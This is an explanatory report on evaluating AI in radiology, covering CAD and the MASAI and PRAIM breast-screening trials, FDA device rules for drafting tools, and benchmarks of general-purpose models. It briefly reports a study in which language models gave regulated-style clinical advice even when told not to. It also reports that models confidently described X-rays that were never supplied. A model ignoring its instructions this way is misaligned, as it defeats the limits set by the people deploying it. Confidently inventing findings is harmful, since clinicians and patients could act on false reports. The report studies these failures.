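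Nishikawa described what he thought happened in a busy clinic. Radiologists glance at the mammogram, look at the marks and then do their real reading. The absence of a mark can then affect where they search. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were significantly less likely to call a visible abnormality suspicious if CAD had failed to mark it and it contained no calcium. That experiment shows that missing marks can mislead readers, though nobody measured how often radiologists broke the labelled order at work. (This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine when the evidence is against it.)

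### How the average hides differences between readers

In the 120-case reader study, CAD's effect varied widely among the 19 radiologists. Seventeen found 11% to 88% more cancers with it. All 19 recalled more healthy women, but the increase was only 5% for one radiologist and 94% for another. Depending on its radiologists, a hospital using CAD could therefore have barely more false alarms or nearly twice as many.

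An experiment by Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), cited by Sivakumar and colleagues, suggests that weaker readers don't always gain the most from AI assistance. When radiologists interpreted chest X-rays with AI assistance, the strong performers stayed strong, but the weak ones did not necessarily improve. Hospitals therefore can't assume that buying software will bring their weakest readers up to standard, nor can makers assume that trainees will gain the most.

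The average gain can be positive even when the software makes a large minority of readers worse. If six of ten radiologists gain 10 percentage points of sensitivity and the other four lose 5, the average gain is 4 points, and with enough cases the study will succeed. An MRMC analysis widens the margin of error to account for such differences, but its result is still an average that gives every reader equal weight. In practice, a radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms a year affects ten times as many women as one who reads 1,000, so the software could do net harm if the four who lose sensitivity are the busiest.

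These differences are hard to measure for any one person. A reader who sees 31 cancers twice may appear to gain or lose several by chance, and Gur and colleagues found that readers differ more in the laboratory than in the clinic. The extremes among the 19 radiologists are therefore probably exaggerated. Publishing each reader's result would still be more useful than publishing only the mean, because a hospital could see whether most readers' results changed in the same direction.

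### The newer trials of AI in breast screening

Current software makes fewer and better marks than CAD did and can rate the whole mammogram, so CAD's record does not settle whether the newer software's gains hold up in practice. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI arm, software called Transpara gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists also had the software's help while reading.

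*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the trial's interim safety analysis of 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both arms. With all the women included, detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. AI increased detection by 29% and reduced reading work by 44%.

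Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The European panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The finding is more encouraging than CAD's extra cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, but overdiagnosed cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast, so tumour size and stage can't show whether the panel is right.

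Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one, are more informative because they include many that the radiologist missed. If AI only helped radiologists find more harmless cancers, the number of interval cancers should stay the same. In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. The analysis was designed to show that AI was not worse, and it did, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, which depends on both screen-detected and interval cancers, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both arms. These results make a benefit likely, though the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

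PRAIM, a German implementation study of 461,818 women, also found gains, but its design was weaker because women weren't randomly assigned to AI. Radiologists using AI found about 18% more cancers, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was 20% higher. If radiologists used it more often for certain kinds of mammogram, some of the difference would come from the mammograms rather than the AI. CAD's early history is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Its first large clinical study, with nearly 13,000 women, reported about 20% more cancers, but a bigger one three years later reported 1.7% more, according to AuntMinnie.

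The MASAI trial measured how many women returned with cancer before their next screening and how much work a hospital saves when most mammograms need only one reader. Neither a reader study nor a standalone test could have measured these. The trial also tested radiologists and AI working together at the natural cancer rate, so its results include the effects of any bad habits the radiologists developed.

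AI had two roles in the MASAI trial, which makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. It decided how many radiologists read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas for them. The trial compared this with reading by two radiologists. In the United States one radiologist usually reads a screening mammogram, so an American hospital that adds the same software is making a different change. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much came from sending risky cases to a second reader.

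MASAI needed more than 100,000 women and about five years from first enrolment to the interval-cancer results. Software changes faster than that. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). Under MASAI's rules, two readers would now examine more of the detectable cancers, which probably helps, although no trial has measured the effect.

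### What a positive or negative result is worth

A positive reader study shows that radiologists can get useful information from the software when they pay attention to it. It is a poor guide to the size of the benefit in practice, which also depends on how common the disease is, how many false marks people will tolerate and how the hospital organises the reading. Even in good reader studies, the gains tend to be modest. *ESR Essentials* describes a study of a commercial AI system for mammograms in which AUC rose by 0.02, to 0.89. Sensitivity rose by about three percentage points and specificity by about two. A result like that justifies a field trial, or careful use while tracking outcomes, but not an assumption that patients will benefit.

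CAD's failure is weaker evidence against reader studies than it appears, because the main claim for Second Look was calculated rather than measured in readers using the product. In *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer*, Elmore and Carney described how difficult it is to move from the enriched tests used for approval to real screening. That difficulty was real, but a better enriched test might have exposed the problem with CAD.

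The study with 19 radiologists suggests how. With CAD, they detected 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. On the standard assumption that a reader's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for women with and without cancer, both pairs of figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.64, so the readers had become less cautious but almost no more accurate. Lehman and colleagues report that a later, large reader study, which used digital mammograms from a major screening trial, found that CAD had no effect on radiologists' accuracy.

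If the FDA had required a reader study like these in 1998 and scored it on AUC, the first CAD products might well have failed. They might also have passed, since a maker would have chosen its cases and readers with care. But a failure would have been valuable. Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year, with no established benefit to the women screened. If the half-point rise in recalls from the 2011 study held nationally at 2008 rates of use, CAD was also sending roughly 100,000 additional women a year for further tests. The study that hinted at the problem was small, with 19 radiologists and 120 cases.

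## When a general-purpose model is regulated as a medical device

Every testing requirement described so far applies only to medical devices. A product can qualify as a device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A company that sells a general-purpose model for drafting chest X-ray reports is therefore selling a device, even though the same model is not a device when sold for summarising emails. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for its advisers that sets no policy, similarly says that developers of foundation models generally don't intend them for a specific medical use, but that a manufacturer can build a device on one.

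### How the FDA establishes intended use

*Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4, in the eCFR) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the firm's statements, the product's design or the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. A disclaimer is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

When the FDA revised this rule in 2021, it rejected requests from some commenters to consider only or mainly marketing claims. *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (Federal Register, 2021) gives the agency's reasons, including a remark by four Supreme Court justices in 2000 that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". Those justices were dissenting, and the majority left the question open, so the FDA's broad reading doesn't rest on a Supreme Court ruling.

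A product's intended use can also change when it passes between firms. A seller who intends a different use from the supplier's must provide labelling for the new use. A company that turns a commercial model into a product that drafts reports therefore can't rely on the developer's statement that the model is not for diagnosis.

### Why the decision-support exemption excludes images

In December 2016 Congress took some software that advises doctors out of the definition of a device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must meet four criteria:

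1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or practice guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

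A tool that drafts reports from images fails the first criterion. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) treats any software function that takes a medical image as input, for a medical purpose, as a device. It also counts pictures taken for other reasons as medical images once someone analyses them for a medical purpose, so a phone photo of an X-ray would presumably count too. The tool's maker has a fair argument on the fourth criterion, since the radiologist has the image on screen and can check each sentence against it, but the software must meet all four.

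The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. In the FDA's view, such software fails the third criterion, but the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under this enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, and the FDA could revise its policy without a new law.

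The FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. Urgency no longer counts against software under the third criterion but still does under the fourth, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides from an FDA presentation (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). A doctor in a hurry has little time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias.

None of this loosens the rules for software that reads images. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that he expected the guidance to have little effect on traditional radiology AI. An analysis by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), also concludes that the guidance is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

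### Five ways to produce a draft report

The same model can sit behind all five of these arrangements, yet the legal position differs in each.

| Arrangement | Is the software a device? | Who must show what to the FDA? |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells image-to-report drafting | Yes | The company must show that its product is safe and effective |
| A hospital builds a drafting tool on a commercial model | Yes | Unsettled: the hospital may owe the same evidence as a company, or none |
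| A radiologist pastes an image into a general assistant | Disputed | In practice, nobody shows anything |
| Software writes an impression from dictated text | Sometimes | Often nobody, if the software meets the FDA's conditions |
| A drafting tool runs in an approved study | Yes | The sponsor may need FDA permission for the study, but need not yet prove that the tool works |

### A company sells image-to-report drafting

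Palmer reports that companies can't sell these tools until the FDA authorises them. The seller must supply the evidence even if another company made the model inside. The 2024 background paper draws on the FDA's policy for off-the-shelf software, under which the manufacturer gives up control of the component but "still bears the responsibility" for the device. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency's August 2026 discussion paper also focuses testing on the finished device.

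This responsibility may be hard to meet. The FDA may ask how the foundation model works and what data its developer trained it on, and the developer may not want to say. The developer might also update the model, which would change the device. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any device with an "unlocked" model, one that can keep changing after release.

It is clearer that a drafting tool needs FDA authorization than which route it should take to get it. According to the 2024 paper, generative AI is likely to raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from a conventional predicate, even when the intended use is the same. A product that raises different questions can't get a 510(k), which points towards the De Novo route for drafting tools. However, Innolitics notes that in December 2025 the FDA used a 510(k) to clear UpDoc, a narrow product with a language model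 that works under a clinician's supervision.

It is also unclear how much of a draft the company's claim has to cover. Aidoc plans reports on more than 100 findings, but Palmer reports that the breakthrough designation for its tool, First Read, applies to detecting and describing four life-threatening ones. A designation doesn't fix the final claim, but if Aidoc sought authorisation for only those four, the FDA would have to decide whether the draft could mention the others, and on what evidence. A radiologist editing the draft would read every sentence, including any the company hadn't tested.

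### A hospital builds its own tool

Suppose a hospital's software staff connect a commercial model to the image archive and instruct it to draft chest X-ray reports, a purpose for which the developer never offered it. In *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, Thompson and Snyder (2023) cite a 2011 FDA rule on software that stores and transfers data from medical devices. Under that rule, a hospital becomes a manufacturer if it modifies general-purpose software to do a device's job, but not if it only buys and uses the software. Thompson and Snyder argue that the same reasoning applies to other medical software.

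An exemption for doctors might cover the hospital. Licensed practitioners who make or alter devices "solely for use in their practice" don't have to register as manufacturers, and many of the FDA's other requirements depend on registration. In guidance from 2022, the FDA gives the example of a doctor who builds an app for recording heart tracings. The doctor may share it with colleagues in the same group practice, but becomes a manufacturer by promoting it to doctors elsewhere.

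A radiologist who programs a drafting tool for personal use fits this exemption fairly well. A hospital that employs engineers to build one has a weaker case. Thompson and Snyder observe that state medical boards, which supervise doctors, aren't set up to review software written by non-doctors, and that some states forbid corporations to practise medicine at all. The FDA has acted on a similar gap before. When hospitals began cleaning and reusing single-use devices to save money, the agency treated them as manufacturers, and Congress backed it in 2002.

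If the exemption applies, nobody has to show the FDA that the drafts are accurate. Otherwise, the hospital must provide the same evidence as a company. Whether the exemption applies depends on who wrote the software and for whom, although the risk to a patient is the same either way.

The exemption is hardest to apply to very large practices. Radiology Partners, an American radiology practice, bought the drafting company Cognita in late 2025 and could in theory claim Cognita's tool as its own. Instead, Cognita has sought a breakthrough designation from the FDA, and Radiology Partners' practices use the tool in research studies. Radiology Partners may doubt that the exemption would cover it, or it may want to sell the tool to others.

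### A radiologist pastes an image into a general assistant

In this case the radiologist has neither made nor sold any software, so the FDA could only pursue the assistant's developer. Developers tend to disclaim medical purposes. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using health records they upload. OpenAI describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026). This disclaimer doesn't mention images, but it is broad enough to cover reading an X-ray.

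Lawyers disagree about how far such a disclaimer protects a developer that knows people use its product for diagnosis anyway. The law firm Mintz (2023) argued that a company's knowledge of medical use is generally not enough to make its chatbot a device. This reading seems too generous to developers, because the eCFR text limits that protection to devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and a general assistant is neither. In its 2021 explanation of the rule in the Federal Register, the FDA put products that it has not authorised for any medical use in a separate category, which includes ordinary foods and cosmetics.

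Quincy Martin and Alex Peile take nearly the opposite position in the Petrie-Flom article, arguing that OpenAI knows people ask its models about their health, and that a product without safeguards against diagnosis is, in effect, designed to allow it. This goes too far in the other direction, because although the regulation lets the FDA consider design and known use, failing to block a use is weaker evidence of intent than building a product for it. The FDA would have a stronger case against a developer that trained its assistant on labelled X-rays and advertised how well it read them.

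A disclaimer also does little to control what a model produces. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* describes a study in which Gary Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania simulated a clinician's use of two language models. Both gave the kind of advice that regulated devices give, even when told not to, and did so most often in simulated emergencies. The study covered clinical advice in general, so it doesn't show how often an assistant would refuse to draft a radiology report.

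Martin and Peile write that the FDA does not currently regulate such chatbots. As the agency applies existing law, a general-purpose model would therefore not have to pass a reader study before a radiologist used it this way. The radiologist is still responsible for the signed report, and a hospital could forbid the practice or set its own evidence requirements.

### Software writes the impression from dictated text

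The impression is the short conclusion of a radiology report. If a radiologist dictates that there is a small nodule in the right lung, software could write the impression and recommend a follow-up scan in line with published guidelines. The software receives only text, so it meets the first criterion. The January guidance lists almost exactly this example among the functions for which the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, provided that a radiologist reviews, revises and finalises the text. Lotter regards this as a reversal of the agency's 2022 position. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, the device rules apply in full.

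The lighter treatment makes sense because the radiologist has already studied the image and described the findings, so they are well placed to notice a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. A radiologist who starts from a machine's draft of the findings lacks that protection.

Text-only software can still be a device. One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that reads mammogram reports and other records and lists options for follow-up. It is a device because doctors can't tell which information it used, what drove each recommendation or whether the developers kept the training and test data separate. A hospital that uses a commercial general-purpose model to write impressions may have trouble supplying those details.

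Urgency also affects whether software counts as a device. Software that uses a radiologist's report of a suspected stroke to advise on a drug or a transfer to another hospital is a device, even though it doesn't analyze the scan itself. A tool that writes impressions for every kind of examination could therefore be regulated for only some patients.

The National Law Review also notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. This could come up often in radiology, where a shadow on an X-ray may have several possible causes. The 2024 background paper warns that a language-model tool meant to summarise a conversation between doctor and patient could introduce a diagnosis that nobody had raised. That would move the tool from summarising to diagnosing, even if its maker didn't intend it to.

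Presto, which drafts reports from other models' findings, could rely on the same distinction. The FDA treats a summary of findings from legally marketed detection software as medical information, not as an image. On that view, a program that only turns such findings into sentences does not analyse images. The argument works only if the FDA has authorised each model that reads the images and the practice uses those models as labelled.

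### A drafting tool runs in an approved study

Doctors can use an unauthorised device on patients in a study. An ethics board, called an institutional review board, must approve the study, and if the device poses a significant risk, the FDA must approve it too. The sponsor has to show that the risks to patients are acceptable, but not that the drafts are accurate enough for the device to be sold, because the study is meant to find that out.

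Whether a drafting tool poses a significant risk is debatable, and may depend on who sees the draft first. A draft that omits a collapsed lung could lead to serious harm, but a radiologist who reads the image properly would catch the omission. In June 2026 Hartford HealthCare was about to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. Barry Stein, a radiologist there, told Palmer that it would have the biggest immediate effect in the hands of clinicians already comfortable looking at X-rays. That suggests emergency doctors might act on a draft before a radiologist had checked it, which is riskier than having a radiologist edit it first.

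Research use could also grow into something close to ordinary use. Sham Sokka, a senior executive at DeepHealth, told Palmer that the industry was moving quickly to "actual deployment", particularly in outpatient imaging and in practices that read scans remotely. An ethics board decides whether one study protects its participants, and has no duty to ask how many similar studies are under way or whether anyone will publish the results. Its approval is therefore not evidence that the tool works, and a hospital shouldn't treat it as a substitute for authorisation.

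### Intended purpose in Europe and Britain

European law also makes a manufacturer state what a device is for. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* considers a company that adapts a general-purpose model to one medical task and must then support its safety claims under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. It argues that the company should work backwards, starting with the intended users, the ways they might use the system and the hazards that could follow, before choosing how to design and limit it. A company building a drafting tool for radiologists can do this, but the developer of a general assistant can't do it precisely because the users might be radiologists, patients or students.

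Britain's AI Airlock, a government programme for trying out the regulation of medical AI, has examined how models can go beyond their stated purpose. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop on products built with language models. It warns that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a model produces, especially without guardrails. One aim of the workshop was to identify early signs in real use that a product's scope is expanding. For example, a drafting tool cleared only to describe findings might begin to recommend treatment. A reader study done before release would miss this if it happened only with prompts or patients outside the study.

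## What benchmarks show about general-purpose models

No regulator currently requires developers to test general-purpose assistants on X-rays, but researchers do test them. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with known answers. A benchmark is a standalone test because no clinician uses the model's output.

### Difficult diagnoses

A benchmark from Ashoka University in India shows how quickly the models have improved. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, September 2025) tested five models on 50 hard cases, about half of them CT scans and the rest MRI scans and X-rays. Each model saw one image per case and had to name the single most specific diagnosis, with half a mark for a partly correct answer. Four radiologists and four trainees read the same cases. Two months later, the same team's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology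 Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that a new model had nearly doubled the best model score.

| Test | Radiologists | Trainees | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadLE v1, 50 cases, September 2025 | 83% | 45% | GPT-5, 30% |
| The same cases, November 2025 | 83% | 45% | Gemini 3.0 Pro, 57% |
| RadLE 2.0, 200 cases, 2026 | 988.7 points of 2,000 | Not reported | Claude Fable 5, 758 points |

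The second version covers 16 models and scores them differently. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a model must rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A confident answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

RadLE 2.0 awards up to 10 points for each of its 200 cases, for a maximum of 2,000, and a wrong answer given with full confidence loses 10. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong scores 400. One that gets 100 right and 20 wrong and declines the other 80 scores 800, although it made fewer correct diagnoses. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, but scored fewer points than Claude Fable 5. Several models would have scored much higher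 if they had guessed less.

The penalty for false confidence is appropriate for testing models that will draft reports, because a radiologist can deal with a gap in a draft more easily than with a confident mistake. But the cases are hard by design, so they show little about a model's accuracy on ordinary chest X-rays, most of which would show no rare disease.

### Questions about chest X-rays

On more routine questions, some models already appear to beat doctors. *ReXVQA* (2025) contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. In a comparison with human readers, MedGemma, a medically trained model, answered 83.84% correctly, while the best radiology resident scored 77.27%.

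*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. It tested eight openly available systems on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%. On the full set of 2,548 questions, one of the systems, a small version of MedGemma, was right 58.2% of the time, barely more often than a text-only MedGemma that never received an X-ray (55.3%).

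The models and questions differ, so one result doesn't refute the other. But a text-only model's score shows how well a model can do on a benchmark without seeing the images.

*ABRA* (2026) has models operate radiology viewing software and tests reading the images separately from the rest of the job. When the test supplied the findings, GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 for marking lesions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00. When the models had to find the lesions themselves, those scores fell to 0.03 and 0.02. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 0.25. Scores fell less for assigning a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.00 to 0.64 on that task.

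*Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) reports the same split between text and images, based on tests of five models on seven radiology tasks. A model with 3 billion parameters came close to models nine times its size on report text, but not on images. A fluent draft is therefore poor evidence that the model read the X-ray well.

### Scoring a draft report

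Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. Reports are harder, because two good ones on the same X-ray may share few words. Suppose the radiologist's report, used as the reference, reads:

"Small left pneumothorax. Moderate right pleural effusion. Heart size is normal."

The patient has a little air around the left lung and some fluid around the right. A model drafts:

"No pneumothorax. Moderate left pleural effusion, unchanged since the previous study. Heart size is normal."

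The draft misses the pneumothorax, puts the fluid on the wrong side and refers to an earlier X-ray that doesn't exist.

The oldest scoring methods count shared words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both reports contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. Here that sequence is the 8 words "pneumothorax moderate pleural effusion heart size is normal". The reports have 11 and 15 words, so the score is 2 × 8 / (11 + 15), or 0.62. A correct draft with different wording might read "A little air around the left lung. Moderate fluid around the right lung. Cardiac silhouette within normal limits." It shares only 4 words in order with the reference and scores 0.28, less than half the dangerous draft's score.

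Label extraction ignores wording and uses a program such as CheXbert to convert each report into labels from a fixed list of findings. The reference has two positive labels, pneumothorax and pleural effusion, and the draft has only pleural effusion. All of the draft's positive labels are correct (precision of 1.0), but they cover half of those in the reference (recall of 0.5), which gives a combined F1 score of 0.67. The draft's error about the side doesn't affect the score, because the labels don't record sides.

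RadGraph turns a report into a network of observations and body parts. In a simplified version that scores only the links, the reference has five: small and left belong to the pneumothorax, moderate and right to the effusion, and normal to the heart size. The draft has four: moderate, left and unchanged belong to the effusion, and normal to the heart size. Two links match, so the score is 2 × 2 / (5 + 4), or 0.44. All three errors now lower the score, but getting the normal heart size right counts as much as getting the size of the effusion right.

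Newer methods have a language model list the errors. A plain count would give three in this example. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each error by its importance, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. Urgent findings have a weight of 1, non-urgent findings that need action 0.5, minor findings 0.25, and harmless findings, such as age-related changes, 0. Normal findings aren't counted.

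A moderate effusion has a weight of 0.5, and a small pneumothorax would probably get the same, so the reference is worth 1.0 in total. The draft earns nothing for the pneumothorax. For the effusion, the wrong side is a significant error and costs 0.5, and the invented comparison costs another 0.5 if the judge considers it significant. The credit is the finding's weight multiplied by the weight's share of weight plus errors:

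0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.17

Dividing by the reference total of 1.0 gives a score of 0.17. If the judge classified the pneumothorax as urgent, the total would be 1.5 and the score would be 0.11.

| Method | Score for the flawed draft | Does the wrong side lower it? | Does the missed pneumothorax? | Does the invented comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.62 | Slightly | Slightly | Yes, as extra words |
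| Label extraction | 0.67 | No | Yes | No |
| Matching of links | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CRIMSON | 0.17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiologist's rating | Probably 2 of 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row uses the scale that Baharoon and colleagues gave to three chest radiologists. A score of 2 means major errors, with most key findings missing or false. A reviewer with access to the patient's records can also check whether an earlier X-ray exists, whereas the automated methods compare only the two texts.

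A template that calls everything normal gets a CRIMSON score of 0, so our draft counts as slightly better than that. Baharoon and colleagues defend such partial credit by arguing that a finding with a wrong detail can still draw the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. That is plausible if the radiologist checks the image. But a radiologist who signs the draft as written would send out a report with fluid on the wrong side, which could be worse than not mentioning fluid. The score therefore depends on an assumption about how radiologists behave, which only a test with radiologists could check.

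### Agreement between the metrics and radiologists

Baharoon and colleagues compared these methods with six radiologists' counts of clinically significant errors in draft reports for 50 cases. Each case had four drafts, each chosen to score well on a different metric. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four sets of drafts. Kendall's τ is 1 if a metric ranks the drafts in the same order as the radiologists and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

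| Metric | Method | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| ROUGE-L | Word overlap | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| CheXbert | Label extraction | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| RadGraph | Matching of findings | 0.41 to 0.64 |
| GREEN | Errors listed by a language model | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| CRIMSON | Errors weighted by severity | 0.61 to 0.71 |

Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.7 means that the metric ranks two drafts in the same order as the radiologists about 85% of the time. That is good enough to compare two versions of a model over thousands of reports, but not to decide whether a particular draft is safe to sign.

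ROUGE-L does surprisingly well, given that it scored the dangerous draft higher in our example. This may be because the drafts sound like the reference, so a difference in words usually reflects a difference in content. General-purpose models often write in a different style. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that sells a competing model, gives Claude Opus 4.7 the lowest score on one of its measures and suggests that the format of the answers may explain the result.

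CRIMSON also ranked drafts correctly in all 30 cases of a separate test of clinical judgment, while no other metric did so in more than 10. The same team designed that test to reflect CRIMSON's principles, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks.

When a language model scores the reports, the results depend partly on which model is used. *RadRef* (2026) describes a metric that needs no reference report, because a second model examines the image and checks the draft against it. With MedGemma-27B as the second model, the metric agreed with radiologists' rankings 73.1% of the time. With the smaller MedGemma-4B, agreement fell to 43.3%, worse than a coin toss. According to ODIN2026's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisers of a 2026 report-writing competition originally chose GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and have been considering GPT-5.6-sol instead, a switch that could change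 every score even if the reports stayed the same.

Expert review avoids this problem, but it is slow, and experts disagree too. *ClinFusion* (2026) had radiologists rank competing systems' reports on several qualities and measured how well the radiologists agreed with each other and with the automated metrics.

### Right answers without the image

A model can do well on an image benchmark without using the images. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray they had not attached, it wrote a structured report ending "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected". In a hospital, a failed upload could produce the same report, which would look like any other normal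 report.

They then ran six benchmarks with and without images. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without them. Guessing can produce a similar figure on yes-or-no questions. If a model scores 70% with images, guessing would score 50%, or 71% of the model's score. MedXpertQA-MM provides stronger evidence because its medical questions have five options, so guessing would score only 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 65.5% with them.

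Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that can't process images on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public questions. It outscored the leading multimodal models on the held-out questions and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. A higher score than a radiologist's on ReXVQA is therefore no evidence that a model reads X-rays better than a radiologist, though this result doesn't prove that MedGemma got its high score in the same way.

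One remedy is to delete every question that any of the tested models can answer without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions across three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's score on MedXpertQA-MM fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. The filter probably overcorrects, because deleting the questions a model guesses correctly leaves those where its first guess is wrong. On a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% after the filtering, below the 20% expected by chance with five options. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

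Lotfinia and colleagues asked models the same question, such as whether there is a pleural effusion, but replaced the X-ray with another patient's for which the opposite answer was correct. A model that reads the image should change its answer. Gemma-4-26B changed only 53.6% of its previously correct answers, and Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4%. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question, with or without a relevant X-ray, which would earn a perfect score on the 452 questions where the finding was always present.

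This test takes few resources and could be run on any model. But all eight systems were open-weight, so the percentages don't apply to the leading commercial assistants.

### Test cases that the model has already seen

Developers train general-purpose models on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, which may include benchmark questions. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) examines this risk for three widely used sets of medical image questions. It notes that nearly every open model with biomedical training was trained on a public collection of more than 1.8 million images from figures in medical papers.

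*EarlyDx* (2026) tested whether models had memorised real radiology reports by giving them the first half of each findings section and asking them to continue. It compared each continuation with the real text and with a randomly chosen report, to account for the stock phrases that radiology reports share. An open model showed almost no sign of recall. For the commercial models, the evidence was too weak to prove memorisation but did not rule out prior exposure to the reports. No external test could rule it out completely, because training on a report can influence a model even if the model can't reproduce the text.

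Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro, when given no images, answered more questions correctly on two benchmarks if the prompt named the benchmark. This is a further hint that the model had been exposed to those benchmarks.

Keeping the cases private is the obvious defence. The RadLE team scores the answers itself and doesn't publish its cases. The Radiological Society of North America has made half of a set of 200 chest X-rays public and held back the rest, and at least three of 17 radiologists confirmed the labels for each study (RSNA Benchmarks, *Publications*, 2026). But outsiders can't check private cases for errors or for questions that give away the answer.

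### One image and no history

RadLE v1 did not provide the reason for each scan or any earlier images, though a radiologist reading a chest X-ray usually has both. It also excluded cases with many possible diagnoses and cases that needed more than one type of scan. These choices make scoring fair, but they remove much of the work that goes into a report.

A model's score can depend heavily on context. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports that OpenAI's o3 answered 67% of questions correctly from the text alone and 72% with the images. Most of its score came from the written part of the question, which can include the patient's history. A benchmark without history may therefore underrate a model that would receive the history in practice. It may also miss errors that arise only when a model has earlier images to misread, such as the invented comparison in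 our draft. Another example comes from *ABRA*, which found that models sometimes left out findings in tasks that followed several lesions over time.

Prompting for a single diagnosis can also lead a model to omit findings it detected. In one RadLE case, GPT-5 identified two abnormal connections between foot bones in its reasoning but included only one in its answer, probably because it was prompted for a single diagnosis. In another, it described signs of overinflated lungs and then classified the chest X-ray as normal, a contradiction that a drafting tool might have put in a report.

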